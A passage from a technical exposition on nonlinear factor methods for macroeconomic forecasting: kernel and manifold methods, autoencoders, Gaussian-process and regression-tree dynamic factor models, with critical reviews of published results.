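3. The factor is Φv = ΦΦ'a = Ka.

K is a T × T matrix, and its entry for months s and t is φ(X_s)'φ(X_t), which measures how similar the two transformed months are. A kernel is a function k that computes this number directly from the original data. With two series, for example, the kernel (x'z)² corresponds to the feature map φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), x'z is 5 and its square is 25. The transformed months are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their inner product is 9 + 12 + 4, which is also 25.

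In practice the columns of Φ rarely have a mean of zero, even if those of X do. The forecaster can correct for this in the similarity matrix, without knowing Φ. The full procedure in Kutateladze is:

1. Compute the similarity k(X_s, X_t) for every pair of months.
2. Centre the matrix. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and add the mean of the whole matrix.
3. Compute the r eigenvectors of the centred matrix K with the largest eigenvalues.
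4. Multiply K by these eigenvectors to get the factors.

Step 4 only changes the scale of each eigenvector, so a least-squares forecast is the same without it. One can also replace products between months with a kernel in the forecasting equation, which gives kernel ridge regression.

### Choosing a kernel

Kutateladze uses three kernels.

| Kernel | Similarity of months s and t | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
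| Gaussian | exp(−γ‖X_s − X_t‖²) | 1 for identical months, falling towards 0 with distance |
| Sigmoid | tanh(γX_s'X_t + 1) | rises with the product of the months but levels off at 1 and −1 |
| Quadratic polynomial | (X_s'X_t + 1)² | covers all series, squares and products |

A function is a valid kernel only if it never produces a similarity matrix with negative eigenvalues. The sigmoid function fails this condition for some settings, but the forecaster can still use the components with the largest positive eigenvalues.

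The polynomial kernel gives most of its weight to products of different series. For 126 unrelated normal series with unit variance, these products account for 97% of the variance of the transformed data, while the original series account for less than 2%. Dividing X_s'X_t by (N + 2)/2 before adding 1 raises the share of the original series to about half. Peter Exterkate and colleagues proposed this scaling in 2016, and Hauzenberger and colleagues adopted it.

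The kernels also differ in how they treat extreme months. Suppose one month in 800 has values ten times as large as usual. That month accounts for about 11% of the total variation with ordinary components, about 92% with the unscaled polynomial kernel, and only about 0.3% with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 0.004. The Gaussian share is so small because similarity cannot fall below zero, however far away the month is.

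### The linear limit

Kutateladze proved that the Gaussian and sigmoid versions approach ordinary principal components, apart from scale and sign, as γ goes to 0. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small, so

exp(−γ‖X_s − X_t‖²) ≈ 1 − γ‖X_s‖² − γ‖X_t‖² + 2γX_s'X_t

Centring removes the constant and the two terms that depend on only one of the months, leaving 2γX_s'X_t. This is proportional to the corresponding entry of XX', the matrix from which ordinary principal components are computed. The sigmoid kernel is nearly linear over a short range, so centring it there also leaves approximately a multiple of X_s'X_t.

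At the opposite extreme, a very large γ makes every month similar only to itself. The similarity matrix then approaches the identity matrix, whose nonzero eigenvalues are all equal after centring. No component captures more variation than any other, so the factors are arbitrary. A reasonable γ depends on the typical squared distance between two months, which is 252 for 126 unrelated series with unit variance.

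| γ | Similarity of two typical months | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.99 | nearly linear |
| 0.004 | 0.37 | nonlinear |
| 0.04 | 0.00004 | nearly arbitrary |

A common rule sets γ to one divided by the median squared distance, which gives about 0.004 here. Kutateladze instead chose γ separately for each forecast, keeping the value from a grid that gave the smallest average error when forecasting the latest five available observations. Because the grid can include values near zero, this procedure can select nearly linear factors when nonlinearity does not help. With only five errors to average, however, the selected γ may partly reflect chance.

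The theory for kernel factors is less complete than for linear ones. For kernels with a finite number of transformed columns, Kutateladze could apply Bai and Ng's results to the transformed data. This requires the factors to influence a substantial share of the transformed columns, including the thousands of products. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many transformed columns. For this kernel, he proved that the estimated eigenvectors converge as T grows if the months are independent, but he notes that the result does not cover dependent data such as economic series.

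### Diffusion maps

Manifold methods treat each month as a point with N coordinates and assume that these points lie on or near a low-dimensional curved surface. They rely on distances between nearby points, because a straight line between two distant points may leave the surface.

Diffusion maps, which Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon set out in 2006, use a random walk that jumps between similar months:

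1. Compute the distance d_st between every pair of months.
2. Convert each distance to a weight, exp(−d_st²/c), which is close to 1 for similar months and close to 0 for different ones.
3. Divide each row of weights by its sum. The resulting matrix P contains the probabilities of jumping from one month to another.
4. Compute the eigenvectors ψ_j of P and their eigenvalues κ_j. Discard the largest eigenvalue, which is always 1 and has a constant eigenvector.
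5. Use κ₁ⁿψ₁(t), …, κ_qⁿψ_q(t) as the factors for month t, where n is the number of jumps.

The map preserves diffusion distance. Two months are close if random walks that start from them have similar probabilities of being at each month after n jumps. This distance depends on many routes, so one misleading link has little effect.

The forecaster has to choose the distance measure, the width c, the number of jumps n and the number of factors q. If c is very large, the approximation for the Gaussian kernel applies here too, and the factors approach linear components. The number of jumps only rescales each factor, so it doesn't affect a least-squares forecast, but it matters if the forecaster shrinks the coefficients. Hauzenberger and colleagues set n equal to the number of months, 240 in their estimation window. A factor with an eigenvalue of 0.99 is then scaled down to 9% of its original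 size, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.9 to about a hundred-billionth. Shrinking the coefficients would practically remove the second factor from the forecast unless the forecaster rescaled it first.

### Locally linear embedding

Locally linear embedding, which Sam Roweis and Lawrence Saul introduced in 2000, describes each month as a mixture of similar months and looks for a map on which the same mixtures hold:

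1. For each month, find its k nearest neighbours.
2. Find the weights ω_ts, adding up to 1, with which the neighbours best reproduce the month. This is a least-squares problem that minimises ‖X_t − Σ_s ω_ts X_s‖².
3. Look for coordinates z_t that the same weights reproduce as closely as possible, by minimising the sum over all months of ‖z_t − Σ_s ω_ts z_s‖². Require the coordinates to have a mean of zero and unit variance and to be uncorrelated, since otherwise placing every month at the same point would be a perfect solution.
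4. To solve this, put the weights in a T × T matrix Ω and compute the eigenvectors of (I − Ω)'(I − Ω) with the q + 1 smallest eigenvalues. Discard the smallest, whose eigenvector is constant, and use the other q as factors.

If a month lies halfway between two neighbours, its weights are one half and one half, and the method is designed to place it halfway between them on the map. It preserves only these local relationships, not the distances between months that are far apart.

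The forecaster has to choose k, q and the distance measure. A small k makes the weights sensitive to noise, while a large k includes neighbours from parts of the surface that curve away. If k is larger than the number of series, many sets of weights reproduce the month exactly, and the forecaster needs a penalty to choose among them. Hauzenberger and colleagues set k with an automatic selection algorithm.

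### Isomap

Isomap, which Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford also published in 2000, tries to preserve the distances between all months, measured along the surface:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of months.
2. Link each month to its k nearest neighbours.
3. Find the length of the shortest path between every pair of months through the network of links.
4. Square these lengths, centre the resulting matrix as for a kernel, and multiply it by −½.
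5. Compute the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the factors.

In the half-and-half panel from the previous section, the months with f = −2 and f = 2 are 4 units apart in a straight line but 7.2 apart along the parabola. Isomap can describe this panel with one factor instead of two, and that factor has deep slumps at one end and strong booms at the other.

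The settings are again k, q and the distance measure. Hauzenberger and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences rather than Euclidean distance. If k is too small, the network may break into pieces with no path between them. If k is too large, links cut across the gaps between parts of the curve, and a single shortcut can change the distances between many pairs of months. When every month is a neighbour of every other, all paths are straight lines, and with Euclidean distances the result is exactly ordinary principal components.

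### Noise in the distances

All three manifold methods have the same difficulty with noise as local principal components. If an activity factor explains 16% of the variance of each of 126 series, a difference in activity of one standard deviation adds only 20 to the squared distance between two months, while noise makes the squared distance vary with a standard deviation of 27. Many of a month's nearest neighbours will therefore be close to it only by chance.

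One remedy is to compute the distances from the leading principal components instead of the original series, which averages out most of the noise. But the nonlinear method can then use only the information in those components. Its factors become nonlinear functions of the linear factors, and a nonlinear forecasting equation might achieve the same result.

### Are the points months or variables?

Each of these methods can also compare variables instead of months. Ordinary principal components give the same factors either way, since these can be obtained from XX' or X'X, but applying a nonlinear function to the entries of the matrix breaks this equivalence. A map of variables shows which series resemble one another, but it has one point for each of the N series and no time dimension, so its coordinates cannot be used as factors in a forecasting equation.

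The published article by Hauzenberger and colleagues defines its kernel between variables, so each entry of the similarity matrix κ compares two columns of X. They compute the factors as XΛ(κ), where Λ(κ) contains the eigenvectors of κ. As written, each factor is a weighted sum of the predictors, so the kernel changes the weights but the factors remain linear in the data.

For standardised series, these weights depend only on the ordinary correlations, because the squared distance between two columns is 2T(1 − ρ) and their inner product is Tρ, where ρ is their correlation. The Gaussian and polynomial kernels in the article therefore contain no information that the correlation matrix lacks. The Gaussian kernel also treats two series with a correlation of −0.9 as less alike than two uncorrelated ones, whereas ordinary components treat them as closely related.

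Other formulas in the article are ambiguous. The weights for locally linear embedding refer to columns of X, but the matrix whose eigenvectors give the factors is T × T, which fits a comparison of months. The diffusion map has jump probabilities between columns, but its points have one coordinate per predictor, as months do. The notation is too inconsistent to show what the software computed. With 30 factors, the average correlation with inflation was 0.106 for the polynomial kernel, 0.108 for ordinary components and 0.052 for the Gaussian kernel. The polynomial result fits the linear interpretation but doesn't prove it. The article's kernel results are therefore not clear evidence for or against kernel components that compare months, as Kutateladze's do.

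### Adding a new month

A forecast needs the factors for the latest month. With ordinary components, the forecaster multiplies the new values by the existing weights. Kernel components work similarly. The forecaster computes the similarity of the new month to each old one, centres these numbers with the old means and combines them with the old eigenvectors. Manifold methods give coordinates only to the months in the original calculation, so they need an extra rule for new ones:

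- For diffusion maps, take the average of the old months' coordinates, weighted by the probabilities of jumping to them from the new month, and divide it by the eigenvalue. Every old month satisfies this equation, since Pψ = κψ.
- For locally linear embedding, find the weights with which the nearest old months reproduce the new one, and apply them to those months' coordinates.
- For Isomap, compute the path lengths from the new month to the old ones through its nearest neighbours, and find the position on the map that fits them best.

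Placing a new point on a diffusion map takes computing time proportional to the number of points already on the map. Long and Ferguson consider this too slow for rapid data streams, and in *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)* they propose a faster version that uses a smaller set of landmark points. With monthly data the computing time is negligible, because the map has at most about 800 points.

Extrapolation is a more serious problem. If a month is far from all earlier ones, its Gaussian similarity to each of them is almost zero. After centring, every such month gets almost the same factor values, whether it was an extreme boom or slump. A linear factor would at least have the right sign. Diffusion maps place an extreme month close to whichever earlier months are nearest, even if they are far away.

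The forecaster can instead recompute the whole map every month. The signs and rotation of the factors may then change, as with ordinary components, so the forecaster has to take the factors' entire history from the newest map and re-estimate the forecasting equation.

Sometimes the forecaster needs a continuous series of factors, for example to plot them or to let coefficients change slowly over time. She can then rotate the new factors to match the old ones over the months they share:

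1. Compute the r × r matrix F_new'F_old from the months that are on both maps.
2. Decompose it into UDV', where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal with no negative entries.
3. Multiply the new factors by UV', the rotation that brings them closest to the old ones.

A large difference after the rotation means that the map has changed shape. In Isomap, this can happen if a new month creates a shortcut. If small changes in k or in the sample alter the shape much, the factors are probably too unstable for forecasting.

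In a backtest, the forecaster has to refit the map at each date, as with supervised compression. The map never uses the target, but a single map fitted to the whole sample would place early months partly according to their distances from later ones.

### Diffusion maps with a Kalman filter

The manifold methods so far do not use the order of the months, so shuffling the rows of the panel would leave each month's factors unchanged. A Kalman filter does use this order. Each month, it predicts an unobserved state from the previous month's estimate, compares the series implied by that prediction with the observed series, and corrects the state based on the difference.

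Shnitzer, Talmon and Slotine (2017), in *Diffusion Maps Kalman Filter for a Class of Systems with Gradient Flows*, combined the two methods and tested them on three tracking problems. In one, the method recovered the position of rodents from recordings of their brain activity. Baker, Capponi and Sidaoui (2025), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Factor Modeling via Manifold Learning*, which they revised in 2026, extended the approach to a panel of predictors and a set of target series. Their method works as follows:

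1. Estimate the recent covariance matrix C_t of the predictors for each month from a trailing window.
2. Compute the distance between months s and t as ½(X_s − X_t)'(C_s⁻¹ + C_t⁻¹)(X_s − X_t). A movement counts for less if it was normal by the standards of the time.
3. Compute a diffusion map from these distances. Baker and colleagues keep 39 factors.
4. Estimate a linear relationship that converts the factors back into the original series.
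5. Set the persistence of each factor from its eigenvalue, so that factors with larger eigenvalues change more slowly.
6. Run the Kalman filter to estimate the factors month by month, and estimate the variances of the errors from the data.

Step 2 inverts a covariance matrix for more than 100 series. Like a regression on all the series, it therefore needs a window with more months than series, or some form of shrinkage.

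The method can also include the targets in the diffusion map. Baker and colleagues recommend this because factors computed from the predictors alone lost most of the predictors' power to explain stock returns. Their stress test, however, uses a special case in which the map comes from the predictors only and returns depend linearly on the predictors.

Baker and colleagues also proved that the eigenvectors of a diffusion map converge to the right functions of the underlying state when the observations come from a time series. Earlier results assumed independent observations. Their proof assumes that the state keeps returning to equilibrium and that every series is an exact function of the state, with no idiosyncratic component. FRED-MD is far from meeting the second assumption, since the eight factors McCracken and Ng estimated explain less than half of its variance.

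### The stress test

Baker and colleagues tested their method on the returns of an equally weighted portfolio of between 1,200 and 1,776 US stocks. The predictors were 124 FRED-MD series and eight other financial and economic variables. The test covered three crises and a longer period from 2004 to 2016. For each month, the method used that month's actual values of 15 variables, including share prices, consumer prices, unemployment, interest rates and exchange rates, to estimate the other 117 variables and the portfolio's return.

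The test included three benchmarks. Standard scenario analysis leaves the other 117 variables at their previous values. Static principal components use past co-movements to estimate how these variables move. Dynamic principal components use five factors and a Kalman filter. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimated monthly return, in percentage points.

| Period | Months tested | Diffusion map and filter | Standard scenario analysis | Static components | Dynamic components |
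|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 – March 1991 | 8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| March – November 2001 | 8 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 15.2 | 2.5 |
| December 2007 – June 2009 | 18 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 101.7 |
| June 2004 – December 2016 | 150 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 26.2 |

Compared with the better of the two principal-component benchmarks, the new method reduced the error by 38%, 13%, 39% and 39% respectively. In the longest test, its forecast was closer to the actual return than the static-component forecast in 77% of months. The dynamic benchmark failed during the financial crisis, with an average error of 102 percentage points for a monthly return, so its result is weak evidence about linear factors in general. The static benchmark had an advantage because Baker and colleagues reported its results for the number of components that turned out best.

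These results measure how well a method can infer the rest of the economy from a given scenario, which is what a bank needs for a stress test. They are not forecast errors, because one of the 15 known variables is the S&P 500 index for the month in question. A forecaster would not know that value in advance, and an equally weighted portfolio of US stocks tends to rise and fall with it. The comparison omits a natural benchmark that needs no panel, a regression of the portfolio's return on the S&P 500's return in the same month.

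The test also used data from the future. The algorithm that Baker and colleagues describe fits the filter on a window that includes the months on which they test it. They also chose the number of factors and the width of the diffusion map from the whole sample. The dynamic benchmark's fitting window includes the test months too, but standard scenario analysis and static components use trailing windows.

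The method could also produce ordinary forecasts, without a scenario. The forecaster would project the factors one month ahead using their estimated persistence and convert them into a predicted return. These forecasts could be much less accurate than the stress-test results suggest, because the method would have to predict the shock itself.

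## Nonlinear compression with neural networks and nonlinear dynamic factor models

With kernel and manifold methods, the forecaster chooses a measure of similarity in advance, and an eigenvector calculation then gives the factors. A neural network instead estimates the nonlinear transformation from the panel. This is more flexible, but it can involve tens of thousands of coefficients, and the result depends on random starting values. Some models estimate the transformation jointly with the movement of the factors over time.

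### The autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the N values of a month into r factors, and the decoder turns the factors back into N values. With one intermediate layer in each half, the calculation is

h_t = g(W₁X_t + b₁), F_t = W₂h_t + b₂ (encoder)

k_t = g(V₁F_t + c₁), X̂_t = V₂k_t + c₂ (decoder)

The matrices W and V contain weights, b and c are intercepts, g is an activation function such as ReLU, and F_t is the narrow layer. The last step of each half has no activation function because factors and standardised series can take any value.

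The loss is the average squared difference between the panel and its reproduction:

loss = (1/NT) · Σ_i Σ_t (x_it − x̂_it)²

Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Training does not use the forecast target. Afterward, the forecaster runs each month's data through the encoder to get F_t and uses it in the forecasting equation, as with principal components.

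A nonlinear activation function lets a decoder capture with one factor what could take several linear factors. For example, the ReLU units max(0, F) and max(0, −F) add up to |F|, so a decoder can reproduce a series that rises in both booms and slumps from a single activity factor F. Linear components would need a second factor to reproduce the same series.

### The linear version

Without activation functions and intermediate layers, the reproduction of the panel is XWD', where W (N × r) holds the encoder's weights and D (N × r) the decoder's. This table has a rank of at most r. The closest table of that rank to X is XV_rV_r', the fitted values from the first r principal components, where V_r contains the first r eigenvectors of X'X. The autoencoder reaches it with

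W = V_rA, D' = A⁻¹V_r'

for any invertible r × r matrix A. Its factors are then XW = (XV_r)A, which are combinations of the principal components. If the r-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one, no other solution exists, so the two methods span the same space. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik analysed this link in 1989, and Brini and Seregina (2026), in *A Nonlinear Target-Factor Model with Attention Mechanism for Mixed-Frequency Data*, build the theory for their own model on it.

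A least-squares forecast that uses all r factors is therefore the same whether the factors come from a linear autoencoder or from principal components. The individual factors differ because A depends on the autoencoder's random initialization. The first unit need not resemble the first component, so a forecast that uses only some of the units, or shrinks their coefficients, changes from run to run.

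The linear autoencoder is also a useful control. If a forecaster trains the same network with and without activation functions, any difference in accuracy comes from the nonlinearity, not the training procedure.

### More weights than data

Suppose the panel has 104 monthly series and the forecaster feeds the encoder the latest 12 values of each, which makes 1,248 inputs. A single-layer encoder with 30 factors has 1,248 × 30 weights and 30 intercepts, or 37,470 parameters. A decoder of the same kind has another 38,688. With 240 monthly observations, the panel has only about 26,000 distinct numbers, since the lags repeat data.

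Thirty principal components of the same inputs also need 37,440 weights, but the eigenvectors determine them uniquely. In a network, each factor has 1,248 weights and only 240 months of data to determine them, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same factor in every month of the sample. Plain gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only in directions that the observed months span, so the weights keep their random starting values in at least 1,008 other directions. Those values have no effect in the sample, but a new month usually has some movement in those directions, which adds noise to its factors.

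A flexible decoder can also memorise the sample. It could assign each month its own value of a single factor and fit a curve through all 240 points. The loss would be zero, but the factor would only identify the month.

Forecasters use three main remedies, often together:

- Early stopping. The forecaster holds back some months and stops training when the loss on them no longer falls.
- Small layers. With current values only and five factors, the encoder above would have 525 parameters instead of 37,470.
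- Averaging over random starts. The forecaster trains the network many times and averages the forecasts.

In a linear regression, early stopping mainly shrinks the coefficients on small principal components. Gradient descent that starts from zero multiplies each component's least-squares coefficient by about 1 − exp(−ks), where s is the component's share of the panel's variance and k grows with training time. For k = 20, the multiplier is 0.96 for a component with 16% of the variance, 0.38 for one with 2.4% and 0.10 for one with 0.5%. Ridge regression with a corresponding penalty of 1/k gives 0.76, 0.32 and 0.09.

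The held-out months should form a block at the end of the sample. With 12 lags as inputs, neighbouring months share 11/12 of their input values. A month picked at random from the middle of the sample would have nearly the same inputs as its neighbours in the training data, so its loss would keep falling long after the network had begun to overfit.

One has to average the forecasts rather than the factors, because the order, sign and scale of the factors differ between runs. If the random start adds variance v to one forecast, it adds only v/m to the average of m runs. Averaging does not reduce the errors from a short sample, because all runs share them.

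### Autoencoder factors in a vector autoregression

Luo, Paige and Griffin (2025), in *Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder*, compared autoencoders with principal components. They extracted five factors from 165 quarterly US series and combined them with the GDP deflator (a broad price index), the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate in a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them.

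Their encoder has layers of 111, 58 and 5 units, and the decoder mirrors it. A plain autoencoder of this shape has about 50,600 parameters, while the first estimation window, from 1965 to 1983, has 76 quarters and 12,540 data points.

They also proposed the grouped sparse autoencoder, which sorts the series into 12 groups, such as prices or interest rates, and multiplies the factors by group-specific weights before decoding. A penalty pushes many of these weights to zero, so each group depends on only a few factors. For each factor, the forecaster chooses in advance one group that depends on that factor alone. Luo and colleagues proved that each factor is then unique up to a transformation of that factor alone, which rules out mixtures of factors.

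The transformation is one-to-one only if the decoder never gives two different factor values the same output, which rules out ReLU. Cross-validation selected a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 10⁻¹⁶ instead of setting them to zero. This variant technically satisfies the condition but is practically identical to ordinary ReLU.

The forecasts run from 1984 to early 2023. The table shows average absolute errors one quarter ahead, relative to those from principal components in a vector autoregression with constant coefficients. In the "varying" columns, the coefficients and the volatility of the shocks change over time.

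| Compression | Deflator, constant | Deflator, varying | Unemployment, constant | Unemployment, varying | Funds rate, constant | Funds rate, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 1 | 0.821 | 1 | 0.811 | 1 | 0.623 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.069 | 0.859 | 0.949 | 0.807 | 1.015 | 0.667 |
| Grouped sparse, linear | 0.941 | 0.795 | 1.031 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.621 |
| Grouped sparse, nonlinear | 0.945 | 0.785 | 0.973 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.617 |

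Letting the coefficients vary cut the forecast errors of principal components by 18% to 38%, far more than any change of compression method did. The plain autoencoder was less accurate than principal components for the deflator and the funds rate, whether the coefficients were constant or varying. Its only clear gain over principal components was 5%, for unemployment with constant coefficients.

Among the models with varying coefficients, the nonlinear sparse version beat principal components by 4% for the deflator and was within 1% of them for the other two targets. It had the lowest error in eight of 12 combinations of target and horizon, but the linear sparse version was nearly as accurate. Activation functions lowered the error by about 1% or less one quarter ahead and by at most 3% four quarters ahead. Most of the improvement over principal components therefore came from the grouping,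 which a linear model can also use.

### Adding dynamics to the network

Like the manifold methods, an autoencoder ignores the order of the months, which wastes information if the factors are persistent. Suppose a factor has unit variance and keeps 90% of its value each month, and the panel measures it each month with noise of variance 0.5. The forecaster can recover 67% of the factor's variance from the current month alone, and 79% if a Kalman filter also uses earlier months. The gain from using earlier months almost disappears when the panel measures the factor precisely, as it does with a strong factor in 100 series.

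*Deep Dynamic Factor Models*, first circulated in 2020 by Paolo Andreini, Cosimo Izzo and Giovanni Ricco, uses an autoencoder to link the series to the factors, which follow an autoregression, as in a linear dynamic factor model. The network was more accurate than an up-to-date linear dynamic factor model in simulations and on real-time vintages of US data, where it was used for forecasts and for nowcasts, which are estimates of the current period before official figures appear. The linear model is a strong benchmark because it also uses the persistence of the factors.

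Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* that deep dynamic factor models and two-step procedures lack a fully consistent statistical framework. In a two-step procedure, for example, the forecasting equation treats the estimated factors as data, so the forecast distribution omits the uncertainty about them. They instead estimate the factors, the nonlinear functions and the dynamics in one probability model.

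### The Gaussian-process dynamic factor model

The model has a measurement equation for each series and a state equation for the factors:

x_it = g_i(F_t) + e_it, e_it ~ N(0, r_i)

F_t = A₁F_{t−1} + … + A_PF_{t−P} + u_t, u_t ~ N(0, Q)

Here each series has its own unknown function of the factors, g_i(F_t), which would be λ_i'F_t in a linear dynamic factor model. The factors still follow a linear vector autoregression, with four lags in the forecasting test.

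A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before the model uses the data, it treats the values of g_i at different factor values as jointly normal, with a covariance that depends on how far apart the factor values are. For one factor, the covariance between quarters s and t is

ξ_i · exp(−½(F_s − F_t)²/ℓ_i²)

The length scale ℓ_i controls the curvature. If two quarters have factors one unit apart, a length scale of 3 gives their function values a correlation of 0.95, so the function bends gently. A length scale of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.004, so the function can change abruptly. The model estimates a length scale for each series and factor, so one series' response can be almost linear while another's curves sharply.

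With several factors, the model can add these terms or multiply them. Multiplying allows interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, which adding rules out, but it takes much more computation. The estimation approximates each function by a sum of sine waves. With eight factors, the additive version needs 64 waves at eight per factor. The multiplicative version needs a wave for every combination, or 65,536 even at four per factor, so Chernis and colleagues did not use it with eight factors.

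The waves cover a range that extends 20% beyond the largest absolute value of the principal components in the sample, and they all equal zero at its two ends. If a record shock pushes the factors to the edge, the approximation therefore pulls the common part of every series towards zero. A forecaster should check where the factor forecasts lie within the range.

A Kalman filter cannot estimate this model because the measurement equation is nonlinear. Chernis and colleagues use a simulation method that cycles through three steps thousands of times:

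1. Given the functions and the dynamics, draw a path for the factors. A particle filter generates many candidate paths and favours those that fit the series.
2. Given the factors, draw the functions, length scales and idiosyncratic variances, one series at a time.
3. Given the factors, draw the coefficients and shock variances of the state equation.

Forecasts come from simulating the factors forward and putting the simulated values through the functions. Putting the average factor forecast through the functions instead would give a different answer. Suppose a series equals the factor when the factor is positive and zero otherwise, and the forecast for the factor has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The function of the mean is 0, but the mean of the function is 0.08, because the factor may turn out positive.

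### How the test scores the forecasts

Chernis and colleagues used 105 series from the quarterly FRED-QD. Their estimation sample starts in 1965 and grows by one quarter at a time. They forecast real GDP, payroll employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate one quarter, one year and two years ahead, over 1992 to 2023. They compared 16 versions of the model, linear and nonlinear, with two, four or eight factors and with constant or time-varying volatility.

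Their scores measure the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution. For a single target, the score is

E|Y − y| − ½E|Y − Y'|

where y is the outcome, and Y and Y' are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower is better. For a forecast without any spread, it equals the absolute error. The energy score does the same for several targets at once, with distances between vectors in place of absolute values.

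A distribution of the right width scores better than one that is too wide, even if the two have the same centre. With normal errors, correcting a distribution that is 50% too wide lowers the score by about 5%. The ratios below are therefore not comparable with relative errors based on squared errors. Chernis and colleagues attribute their model's average advantage to more precise distributions, which for output growth were tighter than the linear model's, especially from 2021 to 2023.

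### Pandemic quarters and interest rates near zero

The benchmark is a linear dynamic factor model with four factors and time-varying volatility. Over the full test, a Gaussian-process model with two factors and time-varying volatility had the lowest joint score at every horizon. One quarter ahead, its score was almost 14% below the benchmark's, and two years ahead it was about 6% below.

If the test ends in 2019, before the pandemic, the gain falls to about 9% one quarter ahead but is still about 6% two years ahead. The pandemic quarters therefore matter mainly for short-horizon forecasts.

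Ending the test in 2007 removes the financial crisis and the years of near-zero interest rates as well. The table shows joint scores relative to the benchmark for 1992 to 2007. All the models in it have time-varying volatility.

| Model | Factors | One quarter | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Linear | 8 | 1.019 | 1.042 | 1.018 |
| Gaussian process, additive | 2 | 1.004 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
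| Gaussian process, additive | 8 | 1.010 | 0.992 | 0.969 |
| Gaussian process, multiplicative | 2 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.953 |

One quarter ahead, the linear model with two factors was the most accurate, and the best Gaussian-process model was about 3% worse. Two years ahead, the Gaussian-process model was about 3% better than the best linear one.

Most of the short-horizon gain outside the pandemic must therefore come from 2008 to 2019. If the benchmark's average score was the same before and after 2008, gains of 1% up to 2007 and 9% up to 2019 imply a gain of about 20% in those 12 years.

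Over the full test period, the best Gaussian-process model improved on the benchmark's one-quarter forecast of the federal funds rate by almost 14%, but before 2008 the two were about equally accurate. A plausible explanation is that the panel includes the change in the funds rate, which stays close to zero when the Federal Reserve cannot cut any further. A linear model with a fixed loading keeps predicting cuts as long as the economy is weak, while a curved function can flatten out.

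Forecasts of the other targets improved less one quarter ahead. The largest improvement for GDP was about 7%, which was not statistically significant. For consumer prices, most Gaussian-process versions beat the benchmark, but a linear model with eight factors did about as well as any of them. There was no gain for employment, and before 2008 the nonlinear models were worse than the benchmark. At longer horizons, a nonlinear model was the most accurate for every target, though the gain for employment was not significant.

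### Does the nonlinear model need fewer factors?

McCracken and Ng found seven or eight factors in FRED-QD, but two were enough for the best Gaussian-process forecasts. Chernis and colleagues conclude that nonlinear factors capture richer dynamics and that a linear model needs more components to reach similar accuracy. Similarly, one nonlinear factor replaces two linear ones in the panel where half the series follow a factor and half follow its square.

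The consumer price results support their conclusion, since the best linear model there used eight factors. The table for 1992 to 2007 does not, because the linear model was also more accurate with two factors than with four or eight at every horizon. This may be partly because a criterion for the number of factors estimates how many forces drive the whole panel, while the test measures how many help to predict four targets.

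The additive and multiplicative versions were about equally accurate, so interactions between factors seem to matter little in this dataset. A forecaster could therefore use the version that takes less compute.

### Nonlinear factors from regression trees

Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, put the nonlinearity in the dynamics instead of the measurement equation. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published a version as *A Nonparametric Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2026). In the notation used here, their model is

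X_t = Az_t + Λμ(z_t) + ε_t

where z_t contains the previous two quarters of all series. The term Az_t is an ordinary vector autoregression. The nonlinear factors μ(z_t) are a few functions of the same lags, and Λ holds the loadings of each series on them. The errors ε_t have a linear factor structure of their own.

Each function is a sum of 250 regression trees. A tree splits the past data with rules such as "the credit spread was above 3%" and assigns a number to each resulting group of quarters. A Bayesian prior keeps the trees small, so each contributes little and no single tree can fit the noise. Another prior shrinks the loadings more strongly for each additional factor, so the forecaster can allow eight factors and estimate from the data how many have an effect.

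The model estimates the trees from next quarter's values, so each nonlinear factor, unlike a principal component, depends on the series it helps to predict. This is a form of supervised compression. With 22 series and two lags, the model reduces 44 predictors to at most eight functions.

Trees can also approximate linear functions, so the split between the linear and nonlinear parts is not unique. After estimation, Clark and colleagues regress the nonlinear factors on the lags and move the linear part into Az_t. This step changes the interpretation but not the forecasts.

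They tested the model on 22 quarterly US series, with forecasts from 2002 to 2023. The benchmark is the same vector autoregression, also with a shrinkage prior but without the trees. The table gives the eight-factor version's energy score for all 22 series, relative to the benchmark.

| Period | Quarters | One quarter | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2023 | 88 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
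| 2002–2007 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2008–2019 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2020–2023 | 16 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Here the pandemic reduced the short-horizon gain. One reason may be that trees cannot extrapolate. A tree returns the same number for every input beyond its most extreme split, so in a record-breaking quarter the nonlinear factors take the values they would have had in the worst earlier quarter. The pandemic also weighs heavily in the average. For the overall ratio to be 0.99 when the earlier periods have ratios of 0.87 and 0.96, the last 16 quarters must make up roughly 40% of the benchmark's total score.

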